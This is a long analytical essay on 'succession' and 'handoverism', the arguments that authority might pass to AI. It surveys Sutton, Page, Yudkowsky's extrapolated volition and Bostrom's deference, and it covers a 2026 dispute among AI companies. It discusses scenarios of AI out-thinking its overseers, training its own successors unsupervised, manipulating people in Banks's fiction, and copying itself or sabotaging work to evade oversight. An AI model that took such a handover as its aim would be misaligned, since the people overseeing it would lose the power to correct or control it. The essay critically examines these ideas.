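Sutton's idea of "succession" also includes augmented people. He expects power to pass to AI or to people whom technology has augmented, and he told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed. Until now, he says, the most interesting things in the universe have been replicators such as plants and people, which can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. He says that AI brings an age of design, in which intelligent things design others. He mainly recommends an attitude toward these machines. He thinks people can choose whether to regard them as offspring or as strangers, and he would choose pride. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) calls AI the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development.

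Patel replied that kinship doesn't guarantee good behavior, since the Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about giving it power. He suggested treating AI as parents treat their children. Parents can't plan their children's careers, but they can raise them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. The question is fair, but parents teach their children not to lie even when they can't define morality.

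### Musk, Page and the word "speciesist"

An argument at a party in California's Napa Valley made the idea of succession famous. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, describes it in *Life 3.0* (2017). Larry Page, Google's co-founder, argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free. Elon Musk kept asking how Page could be so sure that these minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page called Musk a "speciesist", someone who treats a form of life as inferior because it is based on silicon instead of carbon.

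Musk has retold the story many times, and says he admitted to being on humanity's side. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the argument to 2013, while the *New York Times* dates it to 2015. These accounts come largely from Musk and other guests, and Musk had a motive for telling the story because it helped explain his rivalry with Google. The accounts are decent evidence that Page said something of this kind at a party, but they show little about what Google was trying to build.

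Musk's remarks are harder to classify. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and is then no longer needed. An Irish Times columnist quotes a much later post, in which Musk wrote that it "increasingly appears" that humanity is one, and takes this as contempt for people. The later post drops the hope, but it describes what Musk thinks is happening without indicating whether he likes it, much like his older remark about people ending up as pet Labradors. The columnist also traces the idea to Nick Land but doubts that Musk has read him. Moravec is at least as likely a source.

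### Does the cleverer being deserve the future?

Underneath the cosmic language is an argument from the value of intelligence. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025), which rejects it, states its appeal well: if machines do everything better, and people have filled the world with injustice, then standing in the machines' way looks selfish. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Intelligence is what makes a being valuable, whatever the being is made of.
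2. AI will be far more intelligent than people.
3. A future with more of what is valuable is a better one.
4. People should therefore make way for AI.

The first premise draws its moral force from the campaign against speciesism but reverses that campaign's argument. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word in *Animal Liberation* (1975) to argue that human intelligence doesn't entitle people to disregard the suffering of pigs. If greater intelligence did confer a greater claim to the future, clever people would have a claim on everyone else's homes, which nobody at the party in Napa would have defended. A consistent opponent of speciesism would give a conscious machine's interests the same weight as similar human interests, which would rule out cruelty to the machine but wouldn't justify putting it in charge.

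Intelligence may not be valuable without consciousness. Tegmark worries about an AI that kills everyone, colonises the galaxy and has no conscious experience, so that nothing it achieves matters to anybody. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) says it would be an honour for people to be a "steppingstone to greater lifeforms", but its author admits he no longer believes, as he did until recently, that a machine would have to be conscious to take over. A successionist who cares about consciousness would therefore need a reliable test for it before handing anything over, and no such test exists.

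Even if AI systems are conscious and lead better lives than people do, the fourth step doesn't follow, because the machines could exist alongside people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, compares three ways of dividing the universe's resources: everything to humans, everything to vastly happier machines, or 99.99 percent to the machines and the rest to humans. The third is almost as good as the second by the successionist's own standard, and it is also very good for people, because a ten-thousandth of the universe's resources is still a great deal.

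According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also argues from fairness that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He may be right, if they have interests of their own. But ending their servitude wouldn't require putting them in charge. Equal rights, which Shulman and Bostrom also discuss, are the difficult case because software can copy itself. If every copy had a vote, a system that made a billion copies over a weekend could win any election, and a rule meant to be fair to machines would give them control.

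None of this supports hurrying. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which lists Sutton and the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber among those who welcome superhuman successors, argues that such thinkers confuse evolution with progress. It adds that even if one accepts their cosmic ambitions, a slower approach would lose, at worst, a few galaxies a year. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that the part of the universe people could ever affect shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. On those figures, if a year's delay raised the chance of a good successor by one in a million, it would gain about 5,000 times as much as it lost, so even a devoted successionist should be very patient.

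### How common the belief is

There appears to be no published survey of whether AI researchers would welcome machines succeeding humanity. In the largest survey of the field, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 how superhuman AI would turn out. About 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The survey gave human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome, so the results can't show how many respondents might have called extinction good.

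The remaining evidence is journalistic and anecdotal. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the "worthy successor", held in New York in September 2025. The organiser, Daniel Faggella, joked to a former congressman who wanted AI to remain a tool that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. in.gr's *Όταν οι μηχανές θα κληρονομήσουν τη Γη* (2026), a Greek summary of Vox's article, says that people connected with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Their attendance doesn't show that they want AI to succeed humanity, since the former congressman also attended. Faggella's joke was also an admission that the view is rare outside the room.

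Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer quoted in The Irish Times, says he constantly talks to people who want to get out of the machines' way. At one lunch, young AI scientists told him that having a "bio baby" was unethical because parents commit themselves to the child instead of to the AI of the future. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' arguments about AI risk, found five speakers who argued that superintelligence would protect humanity from other threats and four who argued that AI would carry life from Earth into space. The paper counts arguments and does not measure how many researchers hold them.

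*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that ideas of this kind have gained momentum, and distinguishes moderates such as Faggella, who oppose human suffering, from people such as the founder of Way of the Future, a church set up in 2015 to worship an AI god. Company leaders publicly distance themselves from such ideas. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes a May 2026 tweet in which Sam Altman said that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". In a 2017 blog post, however, Altman guessed that humans would either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and fade away or find some way to merge with it.

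### A guardian that works out what people want

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He fears AI more than almost anyone, but he also wrote the most detailed early plan for letting it take charge. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) argues that a superintelligence that did exactly what people told it could ruin them, because people ask for things without foreseeing the results. One that followed its programmers' morals would make those morals permanent, and Yudkowsky asks readers how they would feel if the programmers belonged to al-Qaeda.

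His answer was to have the AI work out what people would want under better conditions. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI models a person's mind, including the reasons behind her wishes. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B.
2. It corrects her mistakes about facts. Fred wants the diamond, so a helpful AI gives him box B.
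3. It extrapolates further, to what she would want if she had thought for longer, were more the person she wishes she were, and had "grown up farther together" with everyone else.
4. It keeps track of how far to trust the result. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for uncertainty about what she would want, "muddle" for conflicts within her wishes, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now.
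5. It does this for all of humanity and acts only where the extrapolated wishes agree. People need less agreement to block something than to make it happen.
6. The procedure is only a beginning. If humanity's extrapolated wish is for a different arrangement, including one in which the AI does much less, the AI replaces itself.

If, after extrapolation, 95 percent of people clearly want an end to malaria and hardly anyone objects, the AI ends malaria. If 60 percent want to abolish meat and 40 percent strongly object, the AI does not abolish it.

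One of Yudkowsky's aims for the plan was to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny, and he hoped that it would give nations no reason to fight over control of the AI. Yet no living person would make the decisions. The AI could tell a disability claimant that a wiser version of herself agrees with its refusal, and she couldn't check this because the evidence is a calculation about a person who doesn't exist. David Estlund's objection to rule by experts applies more strongly here, because the expert now claims to speak for the person it overrules. Yudkowsky did consider a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and could only veto it, but after that the arrangement would be a handover under any definition.

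People's wishes also might not converge. Two thoughtful people who learn more may still disagree, only more precisely. If nearly everything people care about conflicts, the procedure leaves the AI with almost nothing to do, which would be safe but would leave little reason to build it.

Yudkowsky treated the document as out of date soon after he published it. He still considered the idea a reasonable goal for the distant future, but not something to attempt first. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he called it unworkable on a first try, because what the machine would have to be taught is too "weird and complicated" and a failure would kill everyone before anyone could correct it. He and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that governments should stop the development of superintelligence.

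### Bostrom's case for deference

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, took up the plan in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these worries to a large audience. He distinguishes systems that answer questions ("oracles"), systems that carry out a command and wait for the next ("genies") and systems with an open-ended mandate to act in the world ("sovereigns"), the type for which extrapolated volition is a goal.

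Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference holds that people should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because it would probably be right more often than they are on most subjects. He extends this to values, arguing that if the makers of the first superintelligence wrote their own ethics into it, they would probably include errors as bad as those earlier centuries made about slavery. He therefore prefers "indirect normativity", which means giving the AI a method for finding out what to do without fixing the answer in advance.

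Bostrom also considers telling the AI to do whatever is morally right, but people might dislike the result. If morality turned out to demand as much pleasure as possible, the AI might convert everyone into some material that feels pleasure more efficiently, and humanity's guardian would become its successor. He suggests that people could keep the Milky Way and let the AI have the rest of the universe. In a less drastic version, the AI would follow humanity's extrapolated wishes as long as they are morally permissible.

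The case for deferring to AI about facts rests on the familiar argument that the better decider should decide. Bostrom extends this argument to values, where it is easier to challenge because no agreed test can show that a system is better at ethics. People would have to trust the method before seeing any results, and Bostrom acknowledges that a mistake in the method could be permanent.

### The Minds

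Many people in the industry first encountered the idea of benevolent government by machines in fiction. The Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, describe a civilisation of trillions in which vast AIs called Minds run the spaceships and artificial worlds. There is no money or compulsory work, and citizens can change their bodies at will and live for centuries. Banks, a socialist, explained in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) that anyone may call a vote on any issue and every citizen has one vote, though in the stories the Minds usually know how things will turn out.

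Musk named two of SpaceX's landing ships after Culture spaceships and has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, recommends the novels as a picture of life after advanced AI. Amodei ends *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), his essay on what AI could do for people, by discussing *The Player of Games* (1988), in which a man from the Culture defeats a cruel empire at the board game it uses to choose its rulers. Amodei takes the story as evidence that fairness and cooperation win in the end. The essay's title comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan in which machines watch over everyone.

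Amodei's summary leaves out part of the plot. A machine blackmails the player, Gurgeh, into going, and the Minds who send him hide the purpose of the trip. He learns only afterwards that they meant his victory to bring down the empire. The outcome is good and he goes home to a comfortable life, but the Minds manipulated him to achieve it. Readers can love these books without wanting to live under the Minds, and the novels are also ambivalent about machine rule. The hero of *Consider Phlebas* fights for the Minds' enemies because he hates the idea of machines in charge.

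Yudkowsky, who wrote the best-known plan for an AI guardian, disliked the arrangement too. In his 2008 essay *Amputation of Destiny*, he complained that the Minds leave humans with nothing important to do. He argued that it would be better to build a powerful process that isn't a person and doesn't take over the leading role.

### Why fear leads to a guardian

People who fear AI arrive at the idea of a machine guardian through steps that each seem reasonable, none of which requires admiring markets, entropy or speed. They expect competition among companies and states to lead somebody to build superintelligence. They doubt that anyone could control it for long, since it could out-think the people able to switch it off. If control is going to fail, safety depends on the machine's goals, so researchers should try to give it good ones before that happens. Once it has good goals, a human override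 starts to look dangerous, because whoever holds it could be a dictator or a fool. A guardian could also stop anyone from building a second, hostile superintelligence.

The step about the override is the weakest because it depends on people being able to know that the aims are good, which Yudkowsky came to doubt. If they can't know, the override is worth keeping even if the people who control it are unreliable.

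In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi concludes that every plan for building superintelligence either lets AIs take charge, does something worse, or is too unstable to last. The only alternative he knows of is not to build it. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher he quotes, thinks instead that trustworthy AI systems could monitor the others and keep them too weak to endanger the world. thezvi objects that this would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that nobody knows how to set one.

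People also move between the camps. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky urged that superintelligence be built as soon as possible, and in 2000 he founded his institute to build it. He concluded only afterwards that a machine wouldn't be kind merely because it was clever, and he argues against his earlier view in much of his later work.

### A red button

Ezra Klein asked in the *New York Times* on 18 October 2026 what people would lose if an AI guardian worked. In his column "Would You Press This Button?", Americans can press a red button that makes China the world's first superpower. China then gets so far ahead in science and industry that Americans can hardly follow what is happening. In return, Americans become richer than ever, with new medicines and cheap energy, and may never need to work. They can't undo the decision. Klein then replaces China with AI and says the result is roughly what the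 industry's optimists hope for.

The thought experiment assumes that the machines stay friendly, which sets aside the fear of extinction and leaves only the loss of control. Klein thinks that loss matters and has begun. OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts, including solutions to two problems at the centre of his father's research that his father had considered completely out of reach. In another study, the best AI system solved 98 percent of 50 unpublished physics problems for under $3 each, and correctly attributed some apparent errors to the physicists. Klein expects people to lose the rest of their control through gradual disempowerment. Borrowing from the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, he argues that people want recognition and struggle as well as comfort. He concludes that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity".

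Sutton had already given a defender's answer when he told Patel that most people have no influence over nuclear weapons or even their own governments. The title of Faggella's interview with him, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, is blunter. If ordinary people have no control to sell, the button offers them riches and they give up nothing in return. Sutton wants them to concentrate on their own lives and families, over which they do have some control.

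In *Would I Press the AI Button?*, Fondacaro (2026) agrees about the facts but doesn't defend a handover. He writes that living outside the frontier of knowledge and control is ordinary for most people. He thinks Klein is wrong to tie control to understanding, since societies successfully govern hospital scanners through licensing and liability even though few people understand the physics. He cares about whether people have a real say in how their workplaces and public services use AI. He also cites a study of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, which found that their decisions improved after a program beat a top player in 2016.

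The Go players learned from the machine, but Go has fixed rules and the result of a game doesn't affect the public. Fondacaro's argument about institutions is stronger, as long as the institutions can still say no. A licensing board that needs another AI to tell a safe system from a dangerous one can no longer do its job. Sutton's answer overlooks the power that citizens hold together because governments depend on them, a dependence that pressing the button would end.

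Klein's choice of China also affects the reaction, since Americans may recoil at losing to a rival. Danes already live in a world where larger countries lead in science and weapons, and most seem content, but they still govern Denmark. Pressing the button would be much easier to defend if it left every country, town and family in charge of its own affairs, though Klein's account of companies and armies handing over one decision after another gives little reason to expect that.

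### One family or several

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think that people who fear AI and people who want it developed faster share intellectual roots. Google forced Gebru out in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and Torres once believed in some of these ideas. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they group seven movements under one acronym.

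| Letters | Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | Technology should take people beyond the limits of human bodies and minds |
| E | Extropianism | A libertarian transhumanism, active mainly in the 1990s |
| S | Singularitarianism | Superintelligence will soon transform the world, and people should bring it about safely |
| C | Cosmism | Humans and machines should merge and spread through the universe |
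| R | Rationalism | An online community, much of it inspired by Yudkowsky, that tries to reason better |
| EA | Effective altruism | People should do the most good they can with limited resources |
| L | Longtermism | Improving the very long-term future is a leading moral priority |

Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members, funders and a vision of utopia, and that this vision drives the race to build AI as capable as people. They trace this vision to twentieth-century eugenics, which also promised a better kind of human. The evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also argue that talk of distant paradise or extinction distracts from the people AI already harms, such as badly paid data workers. They prefer systems built for a defined purpose, which engineers can test.

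The movements grouped as TESCREAL do have personal links. Moravec, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all moved in the extropians' circles in the 1990s, and the founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through Yudkowsky's institute. But James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), object that the TESCREAL theory resembles a conspiracy theory and leaves out left-wing transhumanists, who want public control of the same technologies. Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) also rejects the grouping as a guide to what its supposed members believe. Many effective altruists, for example, fund mosquito nets and have no opinion about colonizing galaxies.

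An idea's origins don't make it false either. Huxley's politics, for example, have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be safe. The acronym also covers people who disagree about the most important practical question here, since some fund AI companies while others want governments to shut those companies down.

The thesis explains what happened better than it explains what people believed. Yudkowsky had spent most of the previous twenty years warning people about human-level AI when Altman wrote, in February 2023, that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate its arrival by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

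## The dispute among AI companies in 2026

In autumn 2026, leaders of AI companies began accusing one another, mostly without naming anyone, of wanting machines to take charge. The evidence consists of speeches, posts on X, old interviews, a slide from a lawsuit and a news report that relied on unnamed sources. Most of it is good evidence of what people said, but not of what they believe.

### Altman and Wang

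In September, Sam Altman warned the UN Security Council that people could lose their understanding of, and control over, the decisions of more autonomous AI systems, as Castro reports. He wanted powerful AI to stay under human control and international oversight. In November he appeared with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at the DealBook Summit, a *New York Times* business conference, where he rejected the idea of gradually handing society's future over to AI. He also said that month that he wanted people to "have the agency over the future".

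Altman said these things in public, so his words are not in dispute. But a speech against a handover is easy to make, because it doesn't commit OpenAI to building anything differently. He also didn't name a rival. Andrew Curran, a commentator quoted by thezvi, heard "thinly veiled jabs" at Dario Amodei in some of Altman's interviews. That is plausible, but it is Curran's interpretation.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, was blunter. After Anthropic made a breakthrough on a "Holy Grail" mathematics problem, he wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He didn't say who he thought accepted one. His division is called Meta Superintelligence Labs, so he evidently thinks people can build superintelligence and stay in charge, but he didn't explain how in the post.

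### What the unnamed sources claimed

On 25 November the news site Axios connected these remarks to Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision*, reported that top executives were resisting a view common inside the company that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. People familiar with internal discussions described to her a consensus "among some employees". These employees expect people to give up authority safely instead of fighting to keep it, and think that "in many cases" this would be right.

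A consensus among some employees could involve very few people. The Week's *Anthropic* puts the company's staff at 5,300, and agreement among twenty of them would fit the description. Mills doesn't say how many employees hold the view or whether any of them set policy. She also qualifies the view with "safely" and "in many cases", so it could cover someone who wants to hand over air traffic control after years of testing but would never let AI govern.

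It is also unclear who the sources were. People familiar with discussions inside a company may be its current or former staff, or people at other companies who talk to them. thezvi thinks "top AI executives" is largely code for a frequent OpenAI talking point. He also calls the framing uncharitable, because AI systems already make some decisions, including those his own coding agent was making as he wrote.

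The headline described a clash over "surrendering human free will", but the sources talked about decision-making power. Critics connected the two by arguing that giving up decision-making power would gradually lead people to lose their free will. A person whose bank uses software to approve loans still has free will, so the headline made the view sound stranger than it was and easier to deny.

The best support for the report comes from a named source, Dean Ball of OpenAI, who told Mills that the expectation of a handover is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles". But those circles include people at several companies, universities and charities, so his statement isn't specific to Anthropic.

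### Amodei's earlier remarks

Mills also quoted Amodei from two interviews, a podcast and an essay. These quotations are the strongest part of the article because anyone can check them. They also need the most care, because Mills writes that Amodei said AI "should" oversee research, but some of the quotations are predictions.

In an interview with the *New York Times* in February 2026, Amodei said that when lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that society would need time to adapt. This is advocacy, and it is the remark that best fits the accusation. But Mills adds that, by Amodei's own account, people will want "to stay in charge" of many things even if they make worse decisions. Amodei therefore doesn't hold that decisions should always go to whoever makes them better.

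Letting an AI make a life-critical decision can still be delegation. Nobody can take back a car's decision to brake, but the owner can sell the car and the regulator can withdraw its licence. Delegation would become a handover if, for example, hospitals relied on a system for so long that no surgeon could work without it. Amodei doesn't distinguish between delegation and handover in his remark.

His remark about weapons came from a CBS interview in the same month. The Defense Department had demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models, and Amodei was explaining why he refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person. He said that current systems were nowhere near reliable enough, and that an army of drones without human soldiers raised unsolved questions about oversight. He conceded that such weapons might eventually be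 "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries had them first.

The remark about research dates from a November 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Amodei imagined that AI systems would at first work like graduate students, with a biology professor directing a thousand of them. He said this would "flip around" at some point, when the AI systems would become the principal investigators leading the laboratory and "they'll be ordering humans or other AI systems around". He was describing how he expected research to work and didn't say that anyone ought to give AI this authority, but he didn't sound troubled by it either.

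In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) asks how people might live once AI does most work better and more cheaply than they do. One possibility he raises is an economy of AI systems that hand out resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement ultimately derived from human values. Another of his several guesses is a large basic income for everyone. He says all of them have many possible problems and would need a lot of experimentation, and that people would have to prevent exploitative or dystopian outcomes.

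The passage describes a real handover, because people would depend on the judgement of AI systems for their income. Deriving that judgement from human values wouldn't give anyone a way to appeal against it. Amodei doesn't recommend such an economy, but he treats it as one option worth exploring rather than as something terrible.

### "God in a box"

In the Axios report, Mills writes that litigation revealed a years-old product vision slide that summed up the better world Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She doesn't name the lawsuit, and her link leads to a picture on X instead of a court filing.

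Other accounts differ about what the slide was. Obsolete attributes it to Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded Anthropic, and gives a fuller wording in which the phrase is part of a question about what "our vision for a better world (utopia ruled by god in a box)" is in 5, 10 or 15 years, with a joking aside that 15 years equals infinity. thezvi, apparently writing about the same slide, places it in a 2023 presentation on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic wants in place before it builds or releases more capable models.

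The differences affect what the slide can prove. Someone who asks colleagues for their vision and adds a flippant answer in brackets may be teasing them for not having a better one. In a product plan, the same words would look more like a goal. The phrase is also ambiguous, because safety researchers use "boxing" to mean confining an AI system so that it can't act on the outside world, and a god confined in this way wouldn't obviously rule people.

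If the slide is genuine, somebody at Anthropic once wrote the phrase, and thezvi takes it as a sign of how that person was thinking at the time. That doesn't mean the company adopted the idea. In later public remarks, Kaplan has sounded worried about losing control. In December 2025 he told the *Guardian* that letting AI systems train their own successors would be "the ultimate risk", and he asked whether people would keep agency over their lives.

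Amodei's 2024 essay is also evidence against reading the slide as a statement of his beliefs. In it, he complains about AI leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He calls it dangerous to view companies as "unilaterally shaping the world" or to view practical technological goals in religious terms.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered within hours in a post on X, which NDTV Profit reprints. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and compared government by AI with autocracy. For thousands of years, he wrote, defenders of autocracy have claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but argues that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks the argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

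This is essentially David Estlund's position, that governing better doesn't give anyone the right to govern. It contradicts the reasoning that Mills attributes to Amodei, at least where government is concerned. It also means that evidence about how well AI governs shouldn't change his mind.

Autocrats usually take power without asking, so the comparison does not cover a fair election in which voters choose government by AI because they are tired of politicians. Legitimacy would then seem to favour the handover. John Stuart Mill dealt with a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that nobody can freely sell himself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was supposed to justify it. Amodei could make the same argument against a handover that voters could not later reverse, and his mention of self-determination suggests that he might. But the argument would still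 allow a reversible handover, which could become irreversible without another vote.

Amodei wrote that nobody who had read him carefully could have misunderstood him, but the evidence he cites is a little less direct than this suggests. He cites a CBS interview in which he called for AI "to be governed democratically", which doesn't address what AI itself may govern. He also cites a passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* about AI helping citizens find common ground, which he says clearly implies that people should go on making political decisions. Finally, he cites *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), his essay on the risks of powerful AI, which warns about AI companies seizing power. He argues that this implies he also opposes a company seizing power and giving it to an AI system.

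These inferences are fair. He could have made a stronger case by quoting his 2024 essay on the courts, where he hopes AI will make justice more impartial but says explicitly that he isn't suggesting it replace judges. Still, he stated his opposition to government by AI this plainly only in response to the Axios report.

### Tasks that decide who governs

The second half of the post separates governing from the automation of particular tasks, on which Amodei says his views are mixed. He lists four reasons for holding back:

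1. AI systems that build their own successors might improve faster than people can control. Anthropic had said in early November that it didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to do this without meaningful human supervision or understanding.
2. Automating whole jobs may put many people out of work at once, so it may make sense to slow or even stop some uses.
3. Researchers who use AI to study alignment may not be able to trust its work.
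4. People may simply want to keep doing some things themselves, even if AI does them better.

He doesn't think any single body should settle these questions. Society, governments, companies and individual customers would each decide some of them.

The first item shows how hard it is to separate the two halves of the post. Designing a new AI model is a task, like designing a drug. But if AI systems did all of it and nobody understood the result, they would be choosing the aims of the systems that everyone else relied on, without any parliament having voted to hand over anything. Amodei sees the danger and wants limits, but his distinction treats the decision that could matter most for who governs as one of the tasks, on which his views are "mixed".

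His guess about an economy run by AI systems also fits neither of the two halves. A human parliament could keep passing laws while AI systems determined what everyone had to live on. Mills had quoted the passage containing this guess, but Amodei doesn't mention it in his reply.

The post also does not mention the slide or what Anthropic's staff believe. The company's spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Both statements could be true, and Amodei could be sincere, even if Mills's sources are right that some of his colleagues expect and favour a safe transfer of authority.

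### Slogans and products

Amodei ended by accusing some AI chief executives, in turn, of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He wrote that they repeated slogans such as "human control and agency" without changing their products or facing the difficult questions behind the words. In his view, every company sells models that do more and more work on their own and says it has safeguards.

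His best example is autonomous weapons. He thought it absurd for Mills to present him as unusually keen on them when he had risked Anthropic's future by refusing to let the military use existing models for that purpose. He said no other AI company had done the same. The government had responded to the refusal by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

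OpenAI claims to have negotiated similar limits. In February 2026 it signed its own agreement with the Defense Department, which Altman said required human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. Critics doubted that the wording would bind the department. So the two companies differed less in the principle they announced than in what they risked and perhaps in what they obtained.

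A company could show that it meant the slogan by refusing to sell to a benefits office that had abolished appeals, or by limiting how long its agents could run before a person looked at their work. It would lose customers by doing either, which is presumably why companies find it easier to talk about agency in general terms.

Amodei can also be accused of sloganeering. He says that AI must answer to "legitimate democratic processes", and Obsolete asks what these are. In a podcast in February, Amodei suggested that representative governments might have a say in the document that sets out Claude's values, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislatures are so slow. On CBS in September, the interviewer Jo Ling Kent asked whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He replied that he would give it to "the right combination of governments", because one government could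 abuse it as easily as one company could. When she pressed him, he offered only "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance", which he thought would take years.

His worry about a single government is reasonable. But he has also written that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027, so by his own forecast such AI might exist before the oversight does. Obsolete argues that a democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build such systems at all, and doubts that any public would vote for machines designed to replace its labour. It also asked Amodei whether he and Kaplan disavow the slide.

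This is a good objection to the way Anthropic works. It differs from the charge Axios reported, though, because decisions made by a few executives are still made by people. The Week quotes a *Washington Post* article in which a former employee says that many staff think it "responsible" for the company to gain more power, since they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. If that is right, the more immediate danger at Anthropic may be that its own staff have too much authority.

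### Suleyman, Leike and roon

*Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei against the slogans. Suleyman opposes handing decisions over to AI. In 2025 he announced that Microsoft would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay within limits and under human control. His agreement therefore supports Amodei's complaint about empty talk but is little evidence for or against Anthropic. Microsoft has also invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he had less reason than most to take one company's side.

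Jan Leike's response is more relevant to what Anthropic's staff believe, because he leads alignment research there. According to thezvi, he disavows Ball's silent consensus. His denial counts for more than an unnamed employee's would, because he is senior and speaks under his own name. It makes it hard to believe that everyone at the company agrees, though some may.

Leike's career also shows how little the companies differ. In 2023 he co-led a team at OpenAI that aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as capable as a person at making other AI systems safe. He left for Anthropic in 2024 after complaining that OpenAI put products ahead of safety. Both companies have planned to rely on AI for research meant to keep AI under control, the use that Amodei says requires caution.

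At OpenAI, roon undercut his own chief executive's position. He wrote that it is "easy to be against handoff in principle", then described, without defending it, the pressure on organisations to give more of themselves to the machine future. The same words would have fitted Mills's article well if she had found them in an internal message at Anthropic.

### Where "handoverism" came from

The critics' word for all this, "handoverism", appeared in the same weeks. In a post that thezvi reproduces, the writer Ruxandra Teslo said she had talked to the *New York Times* about handoverism, which she defined as "the idea of handing over control to an AI God". A commentator who posts as PoliMath called it a great term for what many people who build AI think. It is unclear who coined it.

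Teslo told the newspaper that the idea reverses Silicon Valley's founding myth, because for the first time the stated goal of a technology is to reduce human agency. That overstates the companies' position, since their leaders were all stating the opposite goal that November. When the reporter asked whether people in the industry realised how much hostility they faced across the country, she answered that some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. Someone like that might fit the label "handoverist" while hoping that Congress would intervene.

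Safety researchers had long discussed a "handoff" or "handover" in a more technical sense, some of them openly. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, asked how developers could tell when AI agents were trustworthy enough to replace human safety researchers. He wrote that his goal was to put himself out of a job, and that what happens to galaxies in a hundred years was for AI systems to figure out. He proposed testing the agents thoroughly and then letting them take over safety work, because they would do it better and faster than people.

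His signed essay comes closer to a published defence of a safe transfer of authority than anything in the Axios report. But he worked at neither company, and he mainly discusses authority over research. The "-ism" label obscures that difference by making a disputed step in an engineering plan sound like a belief about who should rule.

### What the companies tell their models

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave, which are more useful than speeches because staff train the models on them. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own, but for now to give higher priority to not undermining people's legitimate ability to oversee and correct AI systems. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part, but it may not lie, sabotage its work or copy itself to another computer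 to get its way. Anthropic argues that training could give a model bad values without anybody noticing, and people would then need to be able to fix it.

Anthropic also writes in the constitution that it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. It regards giving them high-stakes power that nobody can revoke as a much further step that calls for "extreme caution", and it wants to avoid taking that step now wherever possible.

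This could explain how Mills's sources and the company's spokesperson might both be telling the truth. The constitution prioritizes oversight during the current period of AI development and leaves later periods open. Employees who look forward to a safe transfer of authority in twenty years and employees who dread the idea could both agree with all of that.

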